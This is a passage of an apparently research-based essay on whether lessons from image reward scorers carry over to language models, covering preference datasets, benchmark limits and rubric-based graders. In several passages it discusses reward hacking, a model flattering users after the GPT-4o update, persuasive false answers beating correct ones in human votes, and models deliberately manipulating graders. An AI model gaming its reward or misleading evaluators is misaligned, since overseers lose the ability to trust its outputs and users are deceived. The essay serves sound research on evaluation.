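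These findings can all be true, because the correlation between benchmark scores and usefulness depends on how much the graders differ. Suppose it is 0.87 across a wide range of graders. Among graders whose scores vary only a quarter as much, the same relationship with the same scatter would give a correlation of about 0.40. A developer choosing among the top few graders is in the second situation, so testing each one on the developer's own model and prompts would be a better guide than their benchmark scores.

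### Whose choices the graders learn

Language-model researchers have better data on this question than image researchers do. Unlike HPS v2's data, PRISM and Community record who made each choice and dozens of details about them. The number of people is still small. About 1,400 users supplied PRISM's 57,900 pairs of answers, and about 770 supplied the 137,000 pairs in the part of Community that Verhoeven and colleagues used.

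Their reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from Community users who had at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to how the data were collected, though it could also mean that these users have different preferences that the models don't capture. Almost all of these users joined in a second round of recruitment, which the collection's creators had added to include more people with less education, and the two rounds may have differed in other ways too. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in the users' English or in the topics they discussed.

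Whichever explanation is right, a grader trained without those users predicts their choices poorly, and its average accuracy hides this if they are a minority. To separate the effects of education and recruitment, researchers would have to recruit people of all educational levels at the same time and in the same way.

On some pairs in PRISM, the reward models predicted users' preferences only moderately well, whether or not they had trained on those pairs. These pairs often involved politically charged questions where the preferred answer depends on the user's position, and as with images, a single score can't satisfy users who disagree.

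Benchmarks tend to leave out contested questions. Malik and colleagues wanted answers they could call right or wrong, and they avoided safety questions where users might disagree about what a model should do. This makes the results easier to interpret, but a high score is weak evidence of how a grader handles such questions.

### Where the analogy weakens

A program can check some kinds of text by running tests on code, verifying a formal proof or confirming that an answer avoids the letter u. Hong and colleagues consider this an important difference from images, where rewards are often imperfect proxies for human preferences that can't be verified. A language model can't raise its score on a sound proof checker by making an invalid proof more attractive.

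Whether a task has a reliable check matters more than whether its output is text or an image. An object detector can check whether a picture contains three cats, and Li and colleagues used one to train a grader that selected better images. Text has far more tasks with a reliable check than images do, but most everyday requests to a language model, such as advice on a difficult letter, have none.

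Modern graders can also reason about an answer and apply written criteria. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* argues that these models already encode people's preferences and mainly lack a stable way to apply them. Its method has a vision-language model write criteria that explain people's choices in a few examples, discard the criteria that fail to reproduce those choices, and merge the rest into one rubric. This raised graders' accuracy on image benchmarks by 1.7 to 6.3 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy, for instance, rose from 75.1% to 78.9% on the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2.

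The paper also argues that rubrics make reward hacking harder, because the criteria are explicit and the judge does not change during training. Explicit criteria make it easier for a developer to see why an answer scored well. A fixed judge is less obviously an advantage, since PickScore does not change during training either. These results concern images, so they are better evidence of a difference between old and new graders than of one between images and text.

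Laboratories can also replace a reward model during training. They collect people's choices between the language model's latest answers and train a new reward model on them, so that it learns about the kinds of answers that optimisation has produced. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d among k reward models adds

b·d·log k

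to the true gain. Going from one reward model to two adds as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same each time, which they did not test. It also implies that fresh data repair only the errors that b represents, those on unfamiliar answers, and not the random errors behind a.

Public image scorers are rarely updated with new feedback. Developers still train generators on PickScore, whose data date from 2023, although a company such as Arena can use its own recent votes. But new feedback helps only if it rewards the right thing. The GPT-4o update included fresher data and a new signal from users, and OpenAI thinks both may have contributed to the model's flattery of users.

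### Where the analogy understates the problem

Over-saturation is easy to see in a picture, but a false answer may look exactly like a true one, and telling them apart can take expert knowledge or hours of checking. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a reward model and the labels it learned from. They point out that their experiments leave out another source of error, which is that people can choose answers that only appear to be what they wanted. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

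A small blind comparison by people, the best remedy from the image experiments, is less reliable for language models because people can prefer persuasive false answers to correct ones. Suppose training leaves 90% of a model's answers unchanged and replaces the other 10%, which were correct, with persuasive false ones. If voters prefer the false answers 80% of the time and split evenly on the rest, the new version wins 53% of comparisons (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 80%), even though its accuracy has fallen by ten percentage points.

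Automated checks have the same weakness if a persuasive answer can mislead the judges they rely on. In RewardBench 2's factuality test, two language models independently labeled each answer as accurate or not, and Malik and colleagues kept the label when both agreed. This removes many mistakes. But if both models label a persuasive false answer accurate, it enters the benchmark that way, and a grader that correctly marks it false loses a point.

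Language models could also exploit a grader more deliberately than an image generator does. Gao and colleagues thought their GPT-3 models from 2022 were too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that can. Language models now carry out long tasks on their own, and some can reason about how a grader will score their work.

The contrast with images is only partial, because voters can also miss a generator's loss of variety. They can usually notice that loss by looking at more images, but reading more false answers doesn't help them see that the answers are false.

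### Two readings

The more pessimistic reading is that these failures follow from optimising any imperfect measure with a capable model. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes this position after adapting small grid-based safety-testing games for language models. It calls reward hacking a "structural consequence" of such optimisation and argues that standard improvements to training are unlikely to be enough. It cites flattery by OpenAI's models as a sign that the problem persists in practice.

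The games are much simpler than the tasks people give language models, so they can't establish the claim about capable models in general. The results from Gao and colleagues partly support it, since the true score eventually fell under strong enough optimisation. They also show that the size of the loss depends on the reward model, so a better one could reduce it.

*Auto-Rubric as Reward* represents the more hopeful reading, that the main fault is compressing people's preferences into one opaque number. If so, better criteria and stronger judges would remove much of the problem. Hong and colleagues are hopeful about text because developers can often check an answer directly. Neither argument covers wrong answers that no available judge can detect.

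Experiments on language models directly support some of the lessons from image scorers. Optimising against a learned reward model can lower true quality while the score rises, at least in experiments where a larger model stands in for human judges. Reward models use length and authorship as shortcuts for judging quality, and a benchmark score can fail to identify the most useful of several good graders. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) already teaches that a high reward score is not enough and that developers need held-out human judgments.

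Other lessons are tentative. Image training goes wrong at different points for different generators, so those points can't be used to predict precisely when to stop training a language model. The GPT-4o case suggests that a check can share the training signal's bias, but it is one case without a controlled experiment. It is also unclear whether annotators' backgrounds shape reward models as they seem to shape image scorers, because the best evidence doesn't separate the effects of education and recruitment.

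It is plausible that people will miss persuasive errors, but these studies don't test this. Researchers could do so by training a language model on people's choices, using questions with known answers. Throughout training, two groups would vote on the model's responses, and only one group would see the correct answers. If the two groups' votes increasingly differ, approval from the group that can't see the correct answers is no longer evidence that the responses are improving.
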